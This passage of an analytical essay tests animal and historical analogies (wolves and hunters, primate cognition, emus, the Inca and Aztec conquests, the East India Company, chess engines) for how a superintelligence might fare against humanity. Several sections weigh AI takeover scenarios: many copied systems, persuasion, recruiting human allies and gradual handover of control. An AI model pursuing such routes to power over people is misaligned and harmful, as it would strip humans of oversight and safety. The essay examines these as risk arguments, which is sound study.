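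For *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) later trained the six chimpanzees on longer sequences for more than three years. One of them, Pal, learned to put two-digit numerals in order without mistakes. The human participants did only the version without a memory load, so the study doesn't compare human and chimpanzee memory. The task tested whether Pal knew the order of the numerals, not the quantities they represent. A child can likewise recite the numbers up to ten before she can count ten apples. Pal also depended on people to invent the numerals and teach them to her.

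### Causes that nobody can see

A wolf near a hunter might see him raise a stick, hear a bang and watch another wolf fall. The bullet moves too fast for the wolf to see, and the pressure that drives the bullet is invisible. To connect these events correctly, the wolf would have to think of a cause it has never perceived. Seed and Tomasello (2010) write that nearly all researchers believe primates perceive the same basic world of objects as humans, but that researchers disagree about how well other primates understand causes.

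The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argues that apes are very good at learning which visible events go together but don't reason about unseen things such as weight and force. In one of his experiments, chimpanzees had to use a stick to push food out of a clear tube without letting the food drop into a trap in the middle. Only one chimpanzee, Megan, learned to do this reliably. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was above the food and harmless, she kept avoiding it. She had apparently learned a rule about where to insert the stick, without understanding that unsupported food falls.

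This test is weaker than it looks, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. Adult humans in a similar experiment also avoided it, though they certainly knew that objects fall. Chimpanzees also did better with traps when they could move the food with their fingers instead of a tool, so some of their failures may have come from difficulty handling the tool.

Another of Povinelli's experiments is harder to explain away. He and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii asked chimpanzees and young children to stand a block on end, and sometimes gave them a normal-looking block with a hidden weight that made it fall over. Many children turned the block over and examined the bottom, as if looking for the reason it fell. The chimpanzees kept trying to make it stand but didn't examine it.

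Chimpanzees do, however, seem to reason about some unseen causes, at least familiar ones such as the weight of a banana. Daniel Hanus and Josep Call hid a banana in one of two cups on a balance, and chimpanzees tended to choose the cup that sank. When an experimenter pushed a cup down by hand, the chimpanzees no longer preferred it. The movement looked much the same in both cases, so a simple rule such as "choose the lower cup" can't explain the difference. But chimpanzees reason about unseen causes unreliably. In the noise task of Herrmann and colleagues, they chose the right cup 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

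A person who had never seen a gun wouldn't work out the chemistry of gunpowder from a bang either, but he would probably look for a wound on the dead animal, examine the gun if he could get hold of it, and ask the hunter about it. The children did something similar with the block. Humans facing a superintelligence would have this habit of looking for causes, which the wolf probably lacks, so the wolf's failure to understand the gun is weak evidence about how much people could find out after a first surprise.

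### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli rejected this in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only humans can reason about relations between relations.

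In one matching test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, say two circles, and then has to choose between two squares and a triangle paired with a star. The squares are correct because they are identical to each other, as the circles are, even though they look nothing like the circles. A person uses the same kind of reasoning about relations to understand that gunpowder does for a bullet what an arm does for a stone.

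Animals have passed some tests of this kind. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could match pairs by their relation, which led some critics of Penn and colleagues to argue that symbols explain most of the difference between human and animal minds. Two crows later passed a similar test without specific training on it. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by matching the amount of variety in each pair, because two circles and two squares both have none. Experiments with pigeons and baboons give this reply some support. Both species learn to tell sixteen identical pictures from sixteen different ones but do much worse with only two, even though two pictures can be just as clearly the same or different.

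Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, side with Darwin. They propose that intelligence consists of invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment (having a body, with its needs and sources of knowledge). They find all four to some degree in many animals and conclude that human intelligence doesn't differ qualitatively, except in complex language. That exception is very large, because they also say that written language made possible the communities of knowledge behind science. Without written language, there would be no manual for making gunpowder.

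Both views give some support to Vinge's idea of a mind better than ours in kind. If humans differ from apes only in degree, nothing obvious prevents a machine from going further in the same direction. If they differ in kind, such a difference has arisen at least once, but that doesn't show it could happen again. Reasoning about relations between relations may be a threshold that people have already crossed, which is how defenders of the universality claim see the ability to explain.

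### Three times the brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. By her method, an average human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that carries out much of our thinking and planning. She estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has about 6 billion. The human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size.

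Some writers use numbers like these to argue that small improvements can have enormous effects. The human cortex has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but it gave humans far more than three times the power. A machine that improved on the human brain by a similar factor might therefore gain as much power over humans as humans have over chimpanzees.

The timing of human power is a problem for this argument. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) dates the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago, the start of farming to about 290,000 years later, and the first nuclear weapons to some 10,000 years after that. The human population grew from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to over eight billion now. Human brains did not triple again in that time. People who hunted with spears 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as a modern engineer's,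 so a large brain is not enough to produce a gun.

A defender of the argument can answer that chimpanzees have had the same 300,000 years and still catch termites with sticks. Something about the human brain clearly made the later growth possible. But then the case supports a different conclusion, that a modest change in a mind can start a process with very large effects, though here only after a very long delay. A machine might start another such process, and it might go much faster, but neither follows from the number of neurons.

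In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) adds that the decisive changes between apes and humans may have been those that improved communication. Humans already have that advantage, and machines that learn from human writing would start with much of it, so improving a machine's other abilities wouldn't produce the same leap. She also doubts that AI researchers would find whatever made the difference at the same point in the process as evolution did.

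### Nobody invents a gun alone

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and tools that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson argue that it explains most of humanity's success. People survive in the Arctic and in deserts because they copy methods that thousands of others have gradually improved, often without knowing why the methods work.

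Henrich's cases include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate a lot of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did to make it safe. They grew steadily weaker until they died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All three had human brains and European schooling, but they needed the knowledge of people who lived there.

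Groups can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in northern Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. The group went without both for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them the skills again. The group's intelligence hadn't changed, but it had lost the people who could teach these skills.

Lewis Dean and colleagues tested how knowledge builds up by giving a puzzle box to groups of nursery-school children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages that had to be solved in order, each with a better reward than the last. After thirty hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In most of the groups of children, at least two reached it within a few hours. The children explained the solution to one another, copied one another and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees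 and monkeys did rarely or not at all.

Other species have some of these abilities. In experiments published in 2024, chimpanzees and bumblebees both learned from trained companions how to solve a problem that none of them had solved alone. A simplified calculation shows how a difference of degree in learning could produce a large difference in results. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the skills it inherits and invents *a* new ones. The number of skills stops growing when the losses equal the additions, which happens at *a*/(1 − *r*). If three species each invent one skill per generation and differ only in how well they pass skills on, the one that keeps half its skills ends up with 2, the one that keeps 90 per cent ends up with 10, and the one that keeps 99 per cent ends up with 100.

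So the wolf in the story is up against a civilization, although it sees only one man. If that man had grown up without any teaching, he would have had no gun, and the wolf might well have been right to judge him easy prey.

### Alice, Bob and the machine

Grace uses this explanation of human power against the argument that a machine more intelligent than humans would overpower them as humans overpowered other animals. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has far more power, but not because he is cleverer.

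She concludes that an AI system as clever as one person, with nothing else, would be hardly better off than Alice. A system twice as clever as anyone alive wouldn't have technology twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the technology that everybody shares. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century.

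Grace largely accepts the objection that a machine wouldn't be in Alice's position because it could read what humans have written. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at using humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Books leave out some knowledge, such as what factory workers learn by watching a colleague, but she thinks machines could probably acquire much of that too if people gave them the same opportunities.

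Copying strengthens the reply to the objection that one clever mind can't outdo a society. An engineer needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, and her children have to start from the beginning. Once developers have trained a program, they can copy it with everything it has learned, and a hundred thousand copies would be as many workers as the Manhattan Project had. In the toy calculation, *r* is practically 1 for a copied program. The copies would still need laboratories, uranium and the cooperation of people who control them, and they might all make the same mistakes. Even with these limits, the objection has little force against many machines working together.

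Grace's argument is stronger on what humans would let the machines do. Bob's power depends on being able to own things, sign contracts and have people listen to him. People could withhold these from AI systems or keep the money the systems earn. If the systems mostly sold their work, their discoveries would also add to the knowledge that humans share. Wolves could not grant or deny rights to humans, who never offered them a share in anything.

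The hunter has a vast store of knowledge that the wolf can't access, whereas humans and a machine would start with largely the same knowledge. The machine's advantage would come from using that knowledge faster, more thoroughly or with better coordination among many machines. That could be enough to defeat people, but it differs from the hunter's advantage over the wolf. The machine would gain something closer to the hunter's advantage only if it built up knowledge that people couldn't get or use.

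### The ladder from mouse to Einstein

People often describe the intelligence gap as a distance on one scale. Yudkowsky complains that the usual scale puts the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. His version starts with a mouse, puts a chimpanzee some way above it, and then places the village idiot and Einstein almost together. If he is right, a machine that improves steadily could look unimpressive for years and then pass every human in a short time. Scott Alexander made up scores for such a scale, supposedly based on factors such as evolutionary effort and brain complexity. He gave nematode worms 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. Only a tenth of a point separates *Homo erectus*, which lions often ate, from modern humans, who pass laws to protect lions.

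The scores illustrate well how poorly effort predicts power. But all the humans in Alexander's example score 100, including those who lived before farming, whom lions certainly ate, so the last tenth of a point can't account for the change on its own.

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it can't be measured on a single scale and "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. He says a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He also points out that every living species has been evolving for equally long, so none is an earlier stage of another.

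William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made a similar complaint in 1969, long before Kelly. They criticized their colleagues in comparative psychology for arranging living animals on a ladder that led up to humans, although rats are not the ancestors of cats, nor cats of monkeys. Later results from the tests that Herrmann and colleagues designed don't fit a simple ladder either. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on much of the battery. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains are a small fraction of the size of an ape's. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on the physical tasks but better on the social ones, so their rank depends on which tasks one counts.

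However, some evidence supports the scale. When researchers combined many experiments on primates, some groups of species did better than others across different kinds of task, and those with larger brains tended to score higher. In a study of self-control in 36 species of mammals and birds, absolute brain size was again the best predictor of success. These findings support a rough ordering with many exceptions, but not precise distances between species. All the animals studied rank below humans, so the findings can't show how the scale continues above humans.

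Kelly's objection also proves less than he thinks, because one side can win a contest without being better at everything. A wolf smells and hears better than a man, and a chimpanzee climbs better, but these abilities don't help much against a rifle. A superintelligence could be worse than a squirrel at remembering acorns and still win a conflict with people if it were better at whatever decided that conflict, such as planning, persuasion or designing weapons.

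Kelly expects trade-offs to prevent any single mind from doing everything better than humans, since engineers can't optimize every dimension at once. That is true when resources are fixed. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, according to Klotz, and the body can't supply much more. A data centre has far more energy available, so its builders could improve many abilities together, even if specialized machines would still be better at each one. However, the uneven abilities of current AI systems show that these improvements needn't happen at the same time.

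Kelly is more convincing when he argues that intelligence alone doesn't produce results. He uses "thinkism" to describe the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and he argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The history of the gun supports him, because gunmakers had to test many powder mixtures and barrels, some of which exploded. A more intelligent machine could choose its experiments better and run many at once, but it would still have to do some of them.

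Klotz questions whether intelligence should rank above other traits. He writes that a reasoning cheetah might conclude that speed is the most valuable trait. He prefers to judge species by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence, and mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and raise them slowly. He also cites nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics as dangers that only an intelligent species could create for itself.

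A species' long survival doesn't show that it could win a fight. Horseshoe crabs have an old lineage but would do badly in a war with humans. Most of the dangers mammals now face also come from people, so the risk to large-brained mammals partly reflects how animals fare against a species with cumulative culture. Klotz admits that such culture limits his comparison, because people who can pass on knowledge about dangers might learn to avoid them, which horseshoe crabs cannot do.

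## Field studies and historical records of animals facing humans

A wolf probably can't work out what a bullet is, but it may be able to protect itself without knowing. Field experiments show that wolves and many other wild animals know whom to run from, and records of hunting and extermination show how much that knowledge protects them.

### What hunted animals learn

Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, played recordings to wild mammals at waterholes in the Greater Kruger National Park, which has one of the world's largest remaining lion populations. They did this in the dry season, when leaving a waterhole means giving up scarce water. An animal about ten metres from a hidden speaker heard people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling, dogs barking, gunshots or, as a harmless comparison, birds.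 In 4,238 trials with 19 species, the animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole in 40 per cent less time. Elephants sometimes attacked a speaker that was playing lions, but when it played people they left without ever attacking.

Gunshots frightened the animals no more than lions did. Zanette and colleagues conclude that wildlife recognize humans themselves as the danger and treat shots and barking as lesser signs of it. The response may also have been weak because the speakers played every sound at the volume of ordinary conversation, far quieter than a real shot. Hunters in the area also often use dogs and hand weapons, so many of these animals may never have learned to associate gunshots with death.

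*Wolves and their prey all fear the human "super predator"* (Kasper, Say-Sallaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of experiment on wolves in Poland's Tuchola Forest. In 101 trials with ten packs, wolves ran 2.4 times as often from human voices as from birdsong, and left about twice as fast. They also ran somewhat more often from human voices than from barking dogs, but that difference could be due to chance. Similar experiments elsewhere have compared people with leopards, cougars, bears, dogs and wolves. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* (McGann, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the median result, animals were 2.1 times as likely to flee more or faster from the human voices.

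Polish law protects the Tuchola wolves, but they still fear people, which makes sense because people still kill protected wolves. Kasper and colleagues cite figures for four protected US populations, in which legal killing accounted for 27 per cent of deaths and illegal killing for at least another 37 per cent. The Tuchola wolves are also active mostly at night, when few people are about. Wolves are less nocturnal in the Chernobyl exclusion zone, where there are hardly any people.

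A hunted animal can therefore usefully predict that people are dangerous without knowing how they kill. But playback experiments don't show where the prediction comes from. Hunters might have killed the bold animals and left the timid ones to breed.

Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2017), in *Learning from the mistakes of others*, tried to separate these explanations by tracking 49 female elk in western Canada with satellite collars, each for two to five hunting seasons. If hunters only removed incautious elk, older females would be more careful than younger ones, but no individual would change. If elk also learn, the same female should behave differently as she ages. Statistical models that allowed each elk to change in her own way fitted the data far better than models that didn't.

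As they aged, the elk moved less, which makes meeting a hunter less likely. Near roads they used more forest and steeper ground. They also used steep ground more in the season for bows, which are effective to about 40 metres, than in the season for rifles, which can kill at 300. Females older than nine or ten are almost invulnerable to hunters. Ageing alone might make an elk move less, but it doesn't easily explain why older females used more forest close to roads and less elsewhere. It is less clear that the elk distinguish bows from rifles, because a bow hunter has to come much closer and an elk could respond to that without noticing the weapon.

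Animals can learn this way only if some survive the hunt. Elk live in groups and can flee when another elk is shot. Moose mostly live alone, but a cow can survive when her calf is shot. *Naivety dies with the calf* found that females who had lost a calf to hunters changed how they used the land around roads and settlements in the next hunting season, and that the loss often explained their behaviour better than their age did. Heavy hunting can quickly leave few survivors. If hunters kill 5 per cent of a hypothetical herd each season, about 66 per cent of the animals live through eight seasons. If they kill 40 per cent each season, fewer than 2 per cent do.

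It also needs a danger that keeps giving the same sign. In *Wolves respond differently to human cues as they expand into urban landscapes*, Lazzaroni, Brogi and colleagues (2026) tested wild wolves in central Italy with human voices and with unfamiliar objects left on the ground. Wolves showed fear in 81 per cent of the records after a voice, compared with 39 per cent after birdsong. They showed fear in only 15 per cent of encounters with the first unfamiliar object, and hardly ever ran from an object even when they were afraid of it. The objects were harmless, so this was mostly good judgement. But the first steel trap was also an unfamiliar object on the ground, and a wolf that reacted this way to new things would usually have walked up to it.

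The wolves also became less afraid of the voices as they heard them again and nothing happened. An animal that learns from consequences will become less wary of a danger that doesn't harm it right away.

People can tell one another about an accident and look for its cause, which elk can't do. But like elk, they can learn from an accident only if it leaves survivors and gives some sign they would recognize the next time. We can't tell from the animal studies whether a superintelligence would leave survivors or give such a sign.

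### How people destroyed the wolves

The wolf in the story dies by gunshot. Many real wolves did too, but people also killed them in large numbers with poison, traps and dogs, and by digging pups out of their dens.

Reliable national figures for the share of wolves killed by each method are hard to establish, because officials who paid bounties for a scalp or a pair of ears seldom needed to know how the wolf had died. Montana paid bounties on about 80,000 wolves between 1883 and 1918, a total that covers every method. The records do show which methods people relied on and roughly when.

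On the Great Plains in the 1860s and 1870s, professional "wolfers" shot a bison for bait, laced the carcass with strychnine and came back later to skin the wolves that had eaten from it. A single carcass could kill dozens. Hunters with guns also nearly wiped out the bison, which pushed hungry wolves towards cattle and gave ranchers a stronger reason to kill the wolves. In 1905, Montana passed a law under which the state veterinarian infected captured wolves with mange, a skin disease, and released them to spread it.

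From 1915 the US federal government employed its own hunters, who used poison, traps and guns. By 1942 they had killed more than 24,000 wolves. In Yellowstone National Park, people killed at least 136 wolves between 1914 and 1926. About 80 were pups, which can be taken from a den with little more than a shovel. By mid-century, hardly any wolves remained in the United States outside Alaska and a corner of Minnesota.

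England's wolves disappeared earlier still, probably by about 1500, when guns were too slow and inaccurate to be much use against them. In 1281, King Edward I commissioned the knight Peter Corbet to destroy all the wolves in five counties with men, dogs and "engines", which probably meant traps. Bounties and forest clearing caused much of the remaining decline.

A wolf that learned about guns would have understood one danger but had little protection from the others. It might have kept three hundred metres away from every man and then eaten a poisoned bison with nobody in sight. People could exterminate wolves without guns, so keeping out of range would not have saved the species. We can't tell from the bounty records whether guns killed few wolves or many.

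A general warning that people had methods wolves had not thought of would have been true of the strychnine, the traps and the mange, but hard to act on. A wolf that avoided every carcass it had not killed would have escaped the poison but lost a great deal of food, and its pups would still have been vulnerable in their den.

The naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton spent months in New Mexico trying to kill Lobo, a wolf whose pack preyed on cattle. Seton cut his poisoned baits with a bone knife so that they wouldn't smell of metal, but Lobo left them uneaten. He also detected Seton's traps. In 1894, Seton caught and killed Lobo's mate, dragged her body past a new set of traps and pressed her paw into the earth around them. Lobo followed the scent and was caught. Seton insisted that the story was true, though he shaped it like a storyteller. If it is roughly right, Lobo had learned to avoid both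 poison and traps, but a new way of setting the traps led to his death.

### Similar minds, different fates

The story also suggests that the weaker party dies because the intelligence gap is large. If the size of the gap decided what happens to animals, those closest to humans in intelligence should fare best, but the rough estimates below don't follow that pattern.

| Animal | Number alive | Main reasons |
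|---|---|---|
| Chickens | More than 25 billion | People eat them and their eggs |
| Dogs | 700 million to 1 billion | People keep them, or leave food waste that they live on |
| American crows | Nearly 30 million | They do well on farms and in towns |
| Gorillas | A few hundred thousand | They have lost forest, and poachers and Ebola have killed many |
| Grey wolves | 200,000 to 250,000 | People killed them to protect livestock and later protected them |
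| Hawaiian crows | Little more than a hundred, nearly all in captivity | They lost habitat, and people brought in new predators and diseases |
| Rats | Unknown; about two million in New York City alone | They live on human food and waste, and breed fast |

Gorillas are probably the most intelligent animals in the table, yet chickens outnumber them by roughly a hundred thousand to one. Population size is a poor measure of how well an animal lives, though. A chicken raised for meat usually dies at about six weeks old, and few people would say it has a better life than a gorilla.

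Comparisons between animals of similar intelligence are more informative. Dogs descend from wolves, and neither does clearly better overall on intelligence tests. There are thousands of dogs for every wolf because dogs became useful to people, while wolves ate people's sheep. Hawaiian and American crows are an even closer match. Hawaiian crows are skilled tool users, so low intelligence is unlikely to explain their near-extinction. American crows could feed on corn and rubbish, whereas Hawaiian crows depended on island forests and had no defence against mosquito-borne malaria.

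A change in human aims can change what happens to the same wolves. *What makes a major change of wildlife management policy possible* describes such a case in Poland's Białowieża Forest. After the political changes of 1989, a scientist became vice-minister for environmental protection. Biologists who had studied under him told him that hunters had overestimated the number of wolves and that hunting was harming wolf families from the national park. He banned wolf hunting in the forest that year. The intelligence gap between humans and wolves was the same before and after the ban, and no wolf could have predicted the ban from hunters' past behavior.

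Mountain gorillas benefited from a similar change. Their population in the Virunga mountains grew from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016, after decades of patrols, veterinary care and income from gorilla tourism.

People have tried to get rid of rats for centuries and have mostly failed, which shows that the more intelligent party doesn't always get its way. Eradication is possible. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept rats from settling since the 1950s with constant patrols along its border, and conservationists have cleared them from whole islands. Efforts usually fail because complete eradication is expensive and rats recover quickly. If poison kills 90 per cent of a rat population and the survivors double every two months, the population recovers in about seven months. Humans could not count on surviving in the same way, because a human population that doubled every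 25 years would need more than eighty years to recover from the same loss.

These cases are consistent with the general point of the gorilla problem, since what happens to each of these animals now depends largely on what people want and do. But they don't support inferring extinction from a large intelligence gap. To predict the outcome in any row of the table, you would need to know what people wanted, what the animal was worth to them and where it lived, none of which you could learn from the intelligence gap.

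### The emus and Einstein's cat

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski used animals to argue that greater intelligence does not guarantee control. One of his examples is the Emu War, which he jokes the emus won by adopting guerrilla tactics. In 1932, about 20,000 emus were damaging wheat farms in Western Australia, and the government sent a few soldiers with two machine guns. The birds scattered into small groups that were hard to hit. The government eventually recalled the soldiers, whose commander reported that they had used 9,860 rounds to kill 986 emus.

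The emus were much less intelligent than the soldiers and had no idea what a machine gun was, but most of them survived because they ran fast in different directions over a very large area. The more intelligent side's plan can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a jammed gun or a truck that can't keep up over rough ground.

Australia put little effort into its military campaign against emus. A handful of soldiers spent a few weeks on it, newspapers mocked them, and the government had other priorities. When the authorities relied on bounties instead, hunters claimed them on 57,034 emus in six months of 1934, nearly sixty times the soldiers' total. Farmers also built fences, which kept emus off the wheat without killing them. Emus on smaller islands had nowhere to scatter. Those on King Island and Kangaroo Island died out within a few decades of the Europeans' arrival, and those in Tasmania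 died out later in the nineteenth century. This suggests that the mainland emus survived mainly because they had room to scatter and nobody needed to kill them all.

The bounty was also more effective than the two machine guns, although the guns looked far more frightening than a payment per bird. Even an emu that understood both could not have told which to fear more without knowing how much effort people would put into each.

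Cegłowski also argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Albert Einstein, who could use his arms, would have had to use force, and Cegłowski thinks the cat might have done quite well in the struggle. He concludes that even a superintelligence with a body might find it hard to make people do what it wants.

But people get cats into carriers every day. They leave the carrier open with food inside until the cat is used to it, wrap the cat in a towel, or put a sedative from the vet in its dinner. Hawking could have asked somebody else to do any of these. The cat examples do show that understanding an animal isn't enough without food, a closed door or a pair of hands, which is a fair objection to anyone who derives power from intelligence alone. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because cats don't understand arguments, promises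 or threats. People do, so a machine would have a way of influencing them that Einstein never had with a cat.

### Conquest without an intelligence gap

Some people who warn about AI prefer examples of human conquest to animal cases. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of many thousands nearby. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 2020, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used these cases, along with Portugal's conquests around the Indian Ocean, to argue that a small group with a modest advantage in technology and experience can take over a much larger society. He suggested that an AI might do the same without being vastly more intelligent than people.

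Because the conquered peoples were as intelligent as their conquerors, the conquests can't show what an intelligence gap does, but they do show that one side can defeat the other without one. This makes the warning that humans could lose control more plausible, because a smaller advantage would be enough. It also weakens the argument from lions. If Spaniards could overpower Incas with horses, steel and luck, then dominance alone is not good evidence of greater intelligence.

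The Spaniards also had help. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and many of his subjects had fought on the losing side. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the siege of the Aztec capital, alongside tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. A machine might find human allies in the same way, since people would probably go on competing with one another. But this strategy depends on divisions within the weaker side, and the wolf analogy doesn't include it because hunters don't recruit one pack to destroy another.

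Someone who knows a stronger party's intentions in detail can still miss what will do the most harm. In the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, the most destructive part was smallpox. It reached the capital in 1520, killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population, and left the city much weaker when the siege began. The Spaniards had brought the disease unintentionally and didn't know what caused it, so an Aztec who could read Cortés's mind would have found no plan to use it.

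Unlike wolves, the conquered peoples soon understood what they faced. Within about five years of Atahualpa's capture, Inca soldiers under Manco Inca were riding captured horses, and at Ollantaytambo they flooded the ground to stop the Spanish cavalry. They were too late to recover the empire, although an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. In 1896, Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa with rifles and artillery that it had largely bought from Europeans. A weaker party can adopt a weapon if it can understand it and has enough time. The main difference between the two cases is that Ethiopia had more time.

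The famous conquests are also a selective sample, like an animal analogy that includes the chimpanzee and leaves out the golden retriever. Cortés nearly failed in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed several hundred of his men. In 1528, about 300 Spaniards under Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with the same kinds of weapons and similar hopes. Four of the men who went inland eventually reached Mexico alive. An estimate of how often small forces win would have to include expeditions like that one.

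The East India Company took power more gradually. It began as a trading firm, built an army to protect its business and won several battles. In 1765, the Mughal emperor, who by then had little choice, formally granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. This is perhaps a better comparison for people handing more and more work to machines, since the weaker party gives up control in steps that each seem reasonable or unavoidable. The wolf's story doesn't cover this kind of gradual handover at all, but the Company's history is a poor match for a sudden attack.

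### Whether rivals usually settle down

One optimistic argument is that, across the whole range of relations between species, rivals with different goals rarely destroy each other. On this view, they usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other, and a machine with its own goals would probably do one of these too.

Biologists call cooperation that benefits both parties mutualism. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, and they seem to catch more rodents there than on their own. People protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops. A bee ten thousand years ago would have been right to think humans were dangerous, but if it had understood pollination, it could also have predicted that people would want bees alive. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, although each sometimes harms the other. People hardly ever interact consciously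 with plankton.

Defenders of this argument accept that a superintelligence would be much better at destroying people, but reply that it would also be better at avoiding them or working with them. They think it would choose whichever option took the least effort, so its greater ability is no reason to expect it to destroy people more often.

That reply assumes that greater ability reduces the effort and risk of every option in the same proportion. Suppose destroying a rival takes 100 units of effort and risk, and avoiding it takes 10. If both fall to a tenth, to 10 and 1, avoidance still takes less. But if destruction falls to 1 and avoidance only to 5, destruction takes less. There is some reason to expect uneven reductions, because powerful groups often leave weaker ones alone for fear of retaliation, and that risk falls as the gap in power grows. American settlers had more to fear from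 each other's rifles than from wolves, which could not retaliate.

The argument also depends on which relations between humans and other species you count. Most species have never competed with people for anything, so a count of all species will include many cases of indifference. Large land animals are probably closer to the human case, because people wanted their meat or their land, or feared them. North America lost about 70 per cent of its genera of large mammals around the end of the last ice age, after humans had arrived, although researchers still dispute how much of this the climate caused. Africa lost far fewer. A common explanation is that African animals had lived beside humans from the start and had time to become wary of them.

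Indifference can also be dangerous. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argue against equating intelligence with dominance by pointing out that the spread of plants in the late Devonian period probably helped to cause a mass extinction. The plants changed the atmosphere and the seas. This example supports their claim that a species needs no great intelligence to destroy others, but it also suggests that a superintelligence could harm people even if it ignored them.

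Wolves and humans have had nearly all of these relations, from the domestication of the first dogs to the extermination of wolves in England, so we can't use the share of all species in each group as the probability for a particular pair.

Cooperation depends on communication and lasting usefulness. Grace has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, since ants could do useful work in small spaces if people could explain the job and agree on a price. People and machines can talk, so this obstacle would matter much less. Lasting usefulness is the greater problem. Around 1915, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, most of them working animals. By 1960 it had about 3 million. Farmers weren't hostile to horses, but tractors did the same work and needed no feed in winter.

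## Machines that already exceed people at some tasks

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s. Machines are now better than people at Go as well, and they do original work in mathematics. Humans are the weaker party in these fields, so we can observe directly how the weaker party fares instead of inferring it from wolves. Unlike wolves, people can also say what they expected, what surprised them and how much they understood afterwards.

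### The winner and the moves

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In a hundred games the stronger player might win 99 and lose one, or win 98 and draw two. The best engines probably lead the world champion by roughly this much. Nobody knows the exact figure, because engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines.

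A spectator who knows only the ratings of a chess engine and its human opponent can be almost sure who will win, but will find it much harder to predict the engine's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports how often Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, chose the same move as human players. One strong version matched them about 40 per cent of the time, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, and no version exceeded 46 per cent. An amateur trying to guess the engine's move can do little except pick the move that looks best to him, so 40 per cent is also a fair estimate of how often he would be right.

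If each guess succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the probability of guessing forty moves in a row is 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in eight quadrillion. But the guesses aren't independent, because some games consist mostly of obvious replies. Suppose that in one game in ten, the spectator can guess each move with probability 0.9. He would then guess all forty moves in about 1.5 per cent of those games, or about one game in 700 overall, which is trillions of times more often than the estimate that assumed independence. He would still get at least one move wrong in nearly every game while being right about nearly every winner, which is also the pattern in Vingean uncertainty.

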